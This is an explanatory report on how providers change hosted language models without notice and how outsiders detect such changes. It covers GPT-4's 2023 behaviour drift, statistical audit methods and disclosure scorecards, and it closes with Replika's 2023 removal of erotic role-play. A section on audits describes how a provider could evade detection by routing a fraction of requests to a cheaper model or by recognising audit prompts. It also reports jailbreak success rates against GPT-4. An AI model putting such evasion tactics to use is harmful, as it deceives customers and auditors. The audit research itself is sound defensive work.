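# When AI companies change the models people already use

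## What a provider can change in a model people already use

A large language model is a program that answers questions, writes prose and computer code and, increasingly, carries out tasks for users. Most people use one over the internet, either through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or through another company's product that sends their requests to the same models. The provider, the company that runs the model, keeps it on its own computers and can change it at any time. Users who preferred the old version have no copy to go back to. Since 2023, such changes have led to disputes over companion chatbots, flattery, advertising, coding assistants and an owner's views.

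People have more control over software on their own machines than over a hosted model. An old word processor keeps opening files for as long as the computer lasts, and a programmer who uses someone else's code library chooses when to move to a newer release. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) explains that library makers number each change and programmers test it before adopting it, whereas a hosted model can get new weights, safety rules or servers while the address that customers' software calls stays the same. Models published for download are the exception. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and a team that runs one on its own hardware keeps exactly what it downloaded.

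Central control also lets a provider reverse a mistake quickly, without users having to install anything. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

### The layers of a deployed system

A deployed model is surrounded by other software, and a change to either can alter the answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer.

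The model layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the program turns a question into an answer. Further training changes them. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, a fast everyday model in ChatGPT, that was better at recognising signs of distress and pointed people to crisis services. A provider can also compress the weights by storing each number in fewer bits, which is called quantization. This saves memory and computing time but can make the answers worse. The hosting company Together AI runs gpt-oss-120b in a format named MXFP4, which uses roughly four bits per number. Its competitor Groq offers the same model but, Abraham and Bucknall found, does not state the format, so customers of the two companies may get slightly different behaviour when they pick the same model name.

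A provider can change the system layer without training the model. This layer includes the system prompt, standing instructions that the provider puts before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make its default personality more conversational. The layer also includes classifiers, which are separate models that sort requests or answers, for instance to block risky ones. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's GPT-5 models with a content filter on by default, and OpenAI's own service for developers lacks that filter, so the same request can get an answer from one service and a refusal from the other even though the model's weights are the same.

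A router, which decides which model answers a request, can change a conversation just as much. In autumn 2025, when a message showed acute distress, ChatGPT's router sent it to a slower model that does more working-out before it answers. After the October retraining, OpenAI set the router to send those messages to GPT-5 Instant instead, so a single announcement covered changes to both weights and routing. Providers can also add or remove tools. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for editing documents and code, from its GPT-5.5 models. Providers can also change reasoning effort, the setting for how much working-out a model does before it answers, which affects both cost and delay. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking, explaining that users preferred faster responses.

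The surface layer is what people use to reach the model: a chat app, a coding tool, or the API (the interface through which customers' software calls a model). A provider can change one surface and not another. Anthropic's chat apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and the company's *System prompts* explains that its periodic edits to that prompt do not affect the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions it does not publish. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the company's coding assistant and two related products, and the API had not changed. Abraham and Bucknall also count switching models in mid-session as a surface change.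 ChatGPT has done this openly. Under its March 2026 rules, paying users who used up their allowance for GPT-5.4 Thinking continued on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Any of these changes can be a silent update, which Abraham and Bucknall define as a change that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". When they score companies, they also require the disclosure to tie the change to a named version and an effective date. A retrained model with a dated notice meets this test, but an unannounced adjustment to a safety classifier does not, even if the model's weights are unchanged. A vague promise of regular improvements is not enough either. Neither the definition nor the test depends on intent, so an unannounced bug counts as much as an unannounced cost-saving change. An update stops being silent once it is disclosed. The January cut in reasoning effort appears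 in OpenAI's release notes only in an entry dated 4 February, so on that record the update was silent for twenty-five days.

### Names that stay and models that move

Developers have some protection, depending on whether their software calls a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that stays the same while the provider replaces the snapshot behind it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024 and put ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. A program that called deepseek-chat throughout that time used all ten without any change to its code.

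OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, although OpenAI calls it a snapshot. It first appears in OpenAI's *Changelog* on 5 May 2026 and has five more entries by 24 November. OpenAI suggests using it to try out improvements and recommends other models for serious applications. In its text generation guide, OpenAI strongly recommends that developers pin a production application to a specific snapshot, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and build tests that they can rerun whenever they change versions.

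The format of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether the name refers to a fixed version. Claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias that pointed to a dated snapshot. Claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format but is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that, from that generation on, each name refers to one fixed model and any successor gets a new name. OpenAI offered no dated name to pin for its most capable model of September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the single name gpt-6-astra under both snapshots and aliases.

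Even when a model's name refers to a true snapshot, pinning it fixes the weights, but the provider can still change much of the system layer. Anthropic warns that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each next word) can change while the name stays the same, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, without changing the models' names. The results improved, and OpenAI advised customers who work with images to run their tests again.

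Chat app users can't pin a particular version of a model. The menu offers a product name such as GPT-5.2 Instant, and OpenAI changed that model's tone in February 2026 without changing its name in the menu. Seven of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined run both an API and a chat app, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its app uses.

### What retirement means

A snapshot stays fixed only while the provider offers it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how models are usually withdrawn. An active model may first become legacy, which means it no longer gets updates. A deprecated model still works but has an end date and a recommended replacement. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it switched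 the model off on 30 November. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may be retired with about two weeks' notice. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods.

Providers also shut down dated snapshots. OpenAI is due to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07, the original GPT-5, on 11 December 2026. When a provider moves an alias to a newer model, it may keep the older version available only briefly. In January 2026, OpenAI pointed the alias gpt-realtime-mini at a newer model and told customers which dated name they could use to get the previous one. That dated name stopped working on 23 July.

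A model's retirement is less obvious to a chat user than to a developer, whose program gets an error message. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, old conversations stayed open with their history unchanged and continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models.

A provider can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic says it withdraws models to free capacity for new releases, but it has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point. It also acknowledges that people who value a retired model must switch to another, and that researchers can no longer continue comparisons involving it. A model may also be withdrawn from one service while remaining on another. OpenAI's 2026 withdrawals of GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT did not affect the API, and Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic stopped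 serving it.

### Four causes that look alike

When a chatbot's answers seem worse this week than last, the provider may have changed something deliberately or by mistake. In January 2026, OpenAI deliberately lowered the Standard level of reasoning effort. The same update accidentally reduced the Extended level, which subscribers choose for hard questions, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. Subscribers on both levels saw only that the model spent less time on their questions.

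Bugs can go unrecognised for weeks, even by the provider. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes poor answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, including up to 16% of those for one model, and some answers contained stray foreign characters. Anthropic wrote that it could hardly tell the first complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and that it opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persisted. It also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, which users had no way to check.

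Chance alone can make a model seem to have changed. A model builds an answer piece by piece. It computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a good answer now and a bad one an hour later. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models, three to five times each, and some responses passed every check on one run and failed on another. They also describe a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and take this as a sign of a silent change to the infrastructure. This is weak evidence, because their own results varied so much between runs. Developers used to be able to reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value for it, and Anthropic removed the setting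 from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so a fair comparison now takes many repetitions.

Finally, the users may have changed. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, or mark both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracks votes on pairs of models that did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by roughly 1.5 to 3.75 percentage points a month in every language with at least 20,000 votes. Redesigns of the voting page do not explain the rise, because most had little effect and the few clear jumps were downward. People grew less satisfied with unchanged models, perhaps because their standards rose or because they asked harder questions.

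A developer with a pinned snapshot and saved test questions can begin to separate these causes, and researchers have built statistical tests for this purpose. A chat user has to rely on memory of how the model used to behave.

A provider may deliberately change a model to lower running costs, increase engagement, reduce legal risk, protect itself from rivals, earn advertising income or spread its owner's views. Users can benefit too. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing its weights, and in March it cut back the teaser phrases ("You'll never believe…") in GPT-5.3 Instant's replies. Changes often benefit both the provider and users, which makes motives hard to infer from the change alone. Reducing how much a model reasons before each answer makes it faster for the user and cheaper for the provider. When OpenAI explained its January cut in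 reasoning, it wrote about speed and did not mention cost.

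## GPT-4 in 2023 and how outsiders detect an unannounced change

Outsiders need to establish that a model changed before they can ask why. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and users later disagreed about whether it had changed. By early summer, many enthusiasts were convinced from their own use that it had got worse, and one widely read claim was that OpenAI had degraded it to save computing costs. OpenAI denied this. In July, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published measurements that seemed to prove the enthusiasts right.

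### The March and June versions of GPT-4

OpenAI's API offered two dated snapshots of GPT-4, one from March and one from June 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to both, and to the matching snapshots of the older GPT-3.5. The first version of their study had four tasks: saying whether a number is prime (500 questions), responding to requests the models were supposed to refuse (100), solving easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode (50), and completing visual puzzles by working out a rule from a few example grids (467).

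The largest change was on the prime-number questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Each question included an instruction to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in answers averaging 821 characters. The June version's answers averaged about four characters, in effect just "No". On the programming problems, LeetCode's automatic judge accepted 52% of the March version's answers as delivered and 10% of the June version's.

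The June version did better in other respects. It scored about two points higher on the visual puzzles. It was also more resistant to a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. With the jailbreak added, the March version answered 78% of the sensitive questions directly, and the June version answered 31%.

OpenAI had announced a new version of GPT-4, although Chishti and colleagues cite the fall in runnable code as a change that came without one. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), dated 13 June, OpenAI introduced the snapshot gpt-4-0613 and said that the alias gpt-4 would switch to it on 27 June. Developers who wanted the March version could call gpt-4-0314 instead. The notice covered new features, prices and dates, but not the terser answers or the extra text around code.

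On 20 July OpenAI added that most of its measurements had improved but performance on some tasks might have got worse. It also postponed the March snapshot's retirement from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He still complained that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

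### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) soon objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that all 500 numbers in the study were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They ran their own test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and none with a factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 classified nearly all of them as prime, and the June version classified nearly all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. On their account, GPT-4's default guess had changed from "prime" to "composite". The transcripts supported this. In one, the March version listed every possible divisor of 19,997 and then answered that none of them divided it, without doing any division.

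They also objected to the coding result. The June version put its code inside formatting marks that chat windows use to display code neatly, and LeetCode's judge can't run code that includes them. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

Both objections depend on the distinction between capability, what a model is able to do, and behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models get their capabilities from months of expensive initial training, which providers don't repeat for an existing model. Providers regularly adjust behaviour afterwards with much cheaper fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected behaviour to change while capability stayed much the same, and they found nothing in the study that contradicted this.

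Chen and colleagues revised the paper. They added 500 composite numbers, scored the code again after removing the non-code text, and included several new tasks. The table gives the main results for GPT-4 from both versions.

| Measure | Questions | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly (first version) | 500 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites told apart (revised version) | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
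| Code accepted as delivered | 50 | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removing non-code text | 50 | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 100 | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 1,506 | 97.6% | 22.1% |

With the formatting removed, the June version solved more of the programming problems than the March version, although nine extra problems out of 50 is weak evidence of improvement. The prime-number result is harder to dismiss, because the March version scored 84.0% and the June version scored 51.1%, no better than tossing a coin. If the March version still recognised primes as well as it had in the first study, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right, so it wasn't answering "prime" every time. The critics may have reached a different conclusion because they excluded composites with small factors, whereas the revised study included some easy ones,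 such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3.

This still doesn't show that the June version had lost an ability. Another of the new tasks asked the models to count "happy" numbers, which reach 1 if you keep replacing the number with the sum of the squares of its digits. Without an instruction to reason step by step, the March version got 27.0% right and the June version 32.0%. The instruction raised the March version to 83.6% but the June version only to 35.2%. It had largely stopped improving the model's answers, which is a change in behaviour. The experiment didn't test whether another prompt would have restored the old performance.

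The distinction may matter little to customers, because their software can break either way. The revised study tested a program that answered questions by searching Wikipedia and needed GPT-4's replies in a fixed format. The March version often found the right answer but put it in the wrong format, so the program scored 1.2%. With the June version, it scored 37.8%. The same update that broke other software therefore fixed this program. An average score can hide such gains and losses. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

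The study offers no evidence that OpenAI made GPT-4 worse on purpose, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it.

### How many questions a fair comparison takes

Any sound method of detecting a change in a model needs a baseline for how often the same version gives different answers to the same question. In their revised study, Chen and colleagues measured this for one of the new tasks, answering opinion-poll questions. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of the questions between March and June. When they ran each snapshot twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real difference between the snapshots.

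The simplest method is to repeat a fixed set of prompts. A customer writes down the questions and the rule for passing each one, runs them, saves the results with the date and the model's name, and later runs them again. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies do this formally. A company might require that at least 95% of the database code a model writes passes its tests, and that every piece of JSON (a structured format that programs use to exchange data) is valid. If any category falls below its threshold, someone must review the new model before the company adopts it. They keep the categories separate because a good average can hide a failure in one of them. In their small trial, login and database code stayed mostly stable from one Claude version to the next, while JSON tasks varied. They leave open how many runs are enough.

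Standard statistics gives an answer for simple cases. Suppose that a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The customer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the "power" of the test) and will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of prompts needed in each period is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much right-or-wrong results vary by chance in the two periods, and 0.05 is the fall the customer hopes to detect. Asking the same questions in both periods can somewhat reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

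A person who asks 20 questions before such a change and 20 after it would get, on average, about 18 good answers and then 17. Chance alone typically shifts that difference by about two. Impressions from a few sessions are therefore weak evidence of a moderate decline, even when many people share them. Large changes can be detected with far fewer questions. With only 50 problems, the fall from 52% to 10% in code that ran as delivered is much larger than chance would explain.

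Fixed prompts measure what the customer cares about, but they miss changes in anything the prompts don't test. The customer also can't tell from a lower score whether the provider retrained the model, edited its system prompt or introduced a bug.

### Comparing whole answers

A change can alter what a model writes without affecting its pass rate. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare samples of text without judging whether the answers are right. The tester collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the API being checked and one from a reference, which can be an open model's published weights or the same API at an earlier date. A closed model has no published weights, so the tester can check it for a change only if someone saved its earlier answers.

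The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token, a token being a word or part of a word. It then combines three averages:

distance = (similarity between two reference answers) + (similarity between two current answers) − 2 × (similarity between a reference answer and a current one)

Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two answers from an unchanged model match at 12 of 50 positions on average. A reference answer and a current answer will then also match at about 12, so the distance is about 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, while current answers still match each other at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

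Because samples vary, the distance is rarely zero even when nothing has changed. The tester therefore shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If the original distance exceeds at least 95% of the recalculated ones, the tester concludes that the two sets came from different distributions.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on open models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts to request continuations of Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten answers to each. Across several forms of quantization and watermarking (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-made), the test had a median power of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the training data, even when that data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at detecting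 a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in a model.

In summer 2024 they applied the test to four of Meta's Llama models as served by nine companies. This gave 31 endpoints, each being one model served by one company, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity endpoint failed and every Together AI endpoint passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper declares this conflict of interest and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Only Together AI and Fireworks AI disclosed any optimisation that alters answers. Some differences were large. By this measure, Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

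An endpoint that fails the test is different from the reference, but not necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance from the reference accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. The test also can't show whether the cause is compression, a watermark or a faulty setting. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that different serving software can produce a sizeable distance between two unaltered installations of the same model.

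### Watching token probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which can't be seen in the text of an answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these log probabilities to detect changes cheaply. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates, usually between 5 and 20. They repeat the request to get an average for each candidate. Later they repeat the whole process, calculate the average gap between the old and new figures, and use random shuffling to test whether it is larger than chance would produce.

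The averaging is necessary because the figures fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Providers process requests in batches, so other customers' requests can slightly affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different chips.

In tests on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning and could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand. The test by Gao and colleagues reached the same reliability only when half the weights were removed. Checking a model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents with this method, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

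Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. On 14 endpoints run by Fireworks, for instance, they detected nine changes, or about two a year for each endpoint. They don't try to identify the cause, so a new type of chip can trigger the same alarm as a retrained model. The method is so sensitive that many alarms may concern changes too small for any user to notice. It also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. This was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned the top 20 probabilities and Anthropic returned none.

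*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that doesn't need the probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. Lowering the temperature, the randomness setting, makes such a tie very sensitive to small changes in the model. If one token's score exceeds the other's by d and the temperature is T, the model picks it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T)). With an exact tie, that is 50%. Suppose a tiny change to the model moves the scores apart by 0.01. At temperature 1 the probability rises only to 50.25%, too little to notice. At temperature 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%, so a prompt that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes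 easy to detect on a prompt with a tie, while small changes become undetectable on a prompt with a single clear favourite.

To find these prompts, the tester sends many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues ran the method on 131 endpoints, and on most of the commercial APIs they tried, finding the prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then repeats only those prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has shifted. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that relies on text alone. Testers can't run it as designed on GPT-6 Astra or the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API, because neither lets them lower the temperature.

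### When a provider tries to pass the test

These methods work best if the provider isn't trying to defeat them. Cai and colleagues examined what happens when a company sells access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. Their main example is a quantized, or compressed, copy of the original, which most text-based tests failed to detect. Classifiers that can usually recognise a model family by its style scored between 48% and 52% at telling a compressed model from the original, about the same as guessing. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either. It can rarely give more than its family name, and a system prompt can often make Google's Gemma identify itself as Meta's Llama. On a standard test of general knowledge, the larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% before compression and 77.8% after it. An auditor would struggle to detect such a small drop, but the customer also loses little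 on that kind of question.

A provider can do more to avoid detection. If it sends only a fifth of requests to the compressed copy, the test by Gao and colleagues does no better than chance. It can also recognise likely audit questions, and answer those with the genuine model. An hourly message containing only the letter "x", for example, would be easy to spot.

The strongest protection Cai and colleagues discuss is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. In their trial, it reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once, and delayed the first token by about 16%. Customers would have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. But they can't set up the system themselves, because the provider has to install it and offer the certificates.

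### What providers disclose

Outside tests can show that something changed, but the provider has to explain it. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much nine providers make public about the models they serve. It awards up to 37 points for things like fixed version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety reports that match the product. The average was 16.4 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked that the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so a gap of a point or two between companies means little. A low score means that public evidence is missing and doesn't establish misconduct.

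All nine providers scored zero on whether an outsider can confirm that an answer from the API came from the version described in the provider's safety tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't connect either name to gpt-5-2025-08-07, the version offered in the API. Anthropic comes closest because it names the fixed snapshot it tested, but customers still have to trust that the API serves that snapshot with the same classifiers and system prompt. A stronger link is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can check later that the version hasn't changed.

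Six of the nine companies have terms of service that could discourage outsiders from testing their models. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. They count these restrictions the same way as Cohere's ban, though they are a much weaker obstacle. In their one example of such a clause in use, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

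A simple public record can help outsiders a lot when the model behind an alias changes. A statistical test would probably have flagged many of the ten releases that DeepSeek put behind the name deepseek-chat, but only the company's release notes explain what they were. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek replaced the separate models behind deepseek-chat and its programming alias, deepseek-coder, with a single new model, V2.5. Google's cloud documentation states that an auto-updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model", so developers can expect a switch, but they can't tell from this which snapshot they are using today. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list that matches aliases to snapshots.

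Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of event should oblige a provider to act:

- **A change in capability.** If a model's benchmark results or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or it gains a dangerous new ability, the provider repeats the full safety evaluation.
- **A drift in behaviour.** If answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold while the model's name stays the same, the provider updates its documentation.
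- **A change of component.** If the provider alters a system prompt, classifier, router, tool or computing budget, it records the change publicly within a fixed period.

They also want legal protection for researchers who benchmark models in good faith. These proposals have no legal force, and their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. The first two depend on measurement, so a provider could tune a model to behave consistently on the official prompts while its behavior changes on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting approved outsiders use secret ones, and accept that this would only reduce the problem. The component rule avoids that weakness because a provider knows when it has edited a system prompt, even if no one can detect the effect.

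## Replika in 2023 and what users lose when a companion changes

Replika is a companion app run by Luka, a company in San Francisco. Each user creates a character, also called a Replika, and chats with it as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. In early February 2023, the characters stopped taking part in sexual conversations, though some had done so for years, and many users felt that they had lost someone.

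### What Luka sold and then removed

When Tong (2023) reported on the change for Reuters in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Luka counted 2 million users, 250,000 of them paying. Subscribers paid about $70 a year for the option to make their Replika a romantic partner and for extras such as voice calls. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), Luka also sold a lifetime subscription for $299.99, and roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their Replika.

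Former staff and management disagree about how far Luka was selling sex. Vice reported that Luka's adverts offered "spicy selfies" from the chatbot and implied that lonely people could pay for sexual fulfilment. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on such content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, denied luring anyone with promises of sex. She said the company had advertised risqué pictures only in a short experiment.

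After the change, Replikas answered sexual remarks with lines such as "let's change the subject". Some no longer seemed to remember their users. People on the free version, which officially never included erotic role-play, also said their Replikas' personalities had changed. Luka gave no warning. Kuyda then posted on Reddit about new "safety measures and filters" without explaining what they blocked, so the change fits Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update. The role-play partly returned for some users a few days later, which added to the confusion. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his Replika in the app, told Tong that she was "a shell of her former self". Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines.

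On 24 March, Kuyda let everyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to the January version if they wanted. She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that she also planned a separate app for romance.

Luka's public statements left it unclear whether sexual content had returned. Mann first reported in *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'* that it had, then corrected the article on 30 March because the company said it would not support erotic content. The next day, Luka wrote to the Italian data protection authority that sexual conversations were available to users who had been active on 1 February, but not to newer users.

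### How far the Italian order explains the change

That authority, the Garante, acted just before the change, ordering Luka on 2 February 2023 to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), was mainly about children. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it didn't block people who said they were under age. The Garante also objected that the privacy policy didn't explain how Luka used people's data, particularly children's. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play and did not apply to users outside Italy.

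Luka complied by blocking all access from Italy, so removing role-play in the rest of the world was its own decision. Kuyda told Tong that it had nothing to do with the order or with pressure from investors. She said she wanted to set safety standards and limit the app to "PG-13 romance". The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* reports that she also said Luka had been working on the filters long before the order.

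Luka described the change differently to the Garante, which summarised the company's letters in its final decision, the *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). On 3 March 2023, Luka listed better moderation of inappropriate content among the steps it was taking to meet the Garante's requests. On 31 March, it listed the restriction on sexual conversations among its responses to the order. The letters don't disprove Kuyda's account, because Luka was asking the Garante to lift the ban and had a reason to present everything it had done as compliance. Users noticed the change so soon after the order that Luka probably already had the filters ready or nearly ready. The order may have hastened their release, but neither the letters nor Kuyda's statements show when Luka decided to release them.

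The commercial motive is also uncertain. One investor told Tong that many leading venture capital firms avoid pornography to protect their reputations. Tong also reported that a competitor, Character.AI, had recently stripped pornographic content from its app and soon afterwards raised more than $200 million, though Character.AI said it had never supported such content. Luka, however, was giving up a feature that had helped it sell subscriptions.

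The Garante suspended its ban in June 2023, on conditions that included an age check at registration. In April 2025 it concluded that, at the time of the original order, Luka had broken EU data protection law by failing to identify its legal grounds for using people's data, inform users properly or check their ages. The Garante announced a €5 million fine in May 2025 and opened a second inquiry into how Luka trains its model. Luka had not answered the charges, but it appealed the decision. Courts can overturn such fines. PPC Land reported that in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the same authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point.

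The Garante dealt with who could use Replika and how Luka handled users' data. None of the infringements concerned Luka's changes to existing customers' companions. Consumer law determines whether a subscriber has a claim when a company removes a feature.

### Is it still the same companion?

De Freitas and colleagues tried to measure what users had lost. They attribute users' reaction to "identity discontinuity", the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual. The idea comes from research showing that people are more likely to see someone as a different person after a change in moral character or personality than after memory loss, even when judging a relative with a degenerative brain disease.

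The researchers first ran two surveys on how attached users were to Replika. In the first, 101 users rated their relationship with Replika as closer, more satisfying and more supportive than their relationship with a close friend, but less so than with a close family member. In the second, 120 users imagined losing various things for ever and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more, which suggests that the mourning questions measured something other than annoyance.

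To study the real event, the researchers collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from January and February 2023, from every Reddit forum with "replika" in its name, and used a classifier to sort them by tone. Before 3 February, the forums received about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. From then until the end of the month, they received 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by four around another Replika update in June 2023, so the season and the usual complaints about updates don't explain the rise.

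The paper reports a Cohen's d of 1.84 for the contrast with 2022. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual measurements. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Each measurement here is one day's posts, so the figure means that the days after the update were very different from ordinary days, but it does not measure how badly the average user felt.

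Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Posts containing terms linked to poor mental health, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts the classifier had labelled sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the Replika, and 40 described losing the Replika completely.

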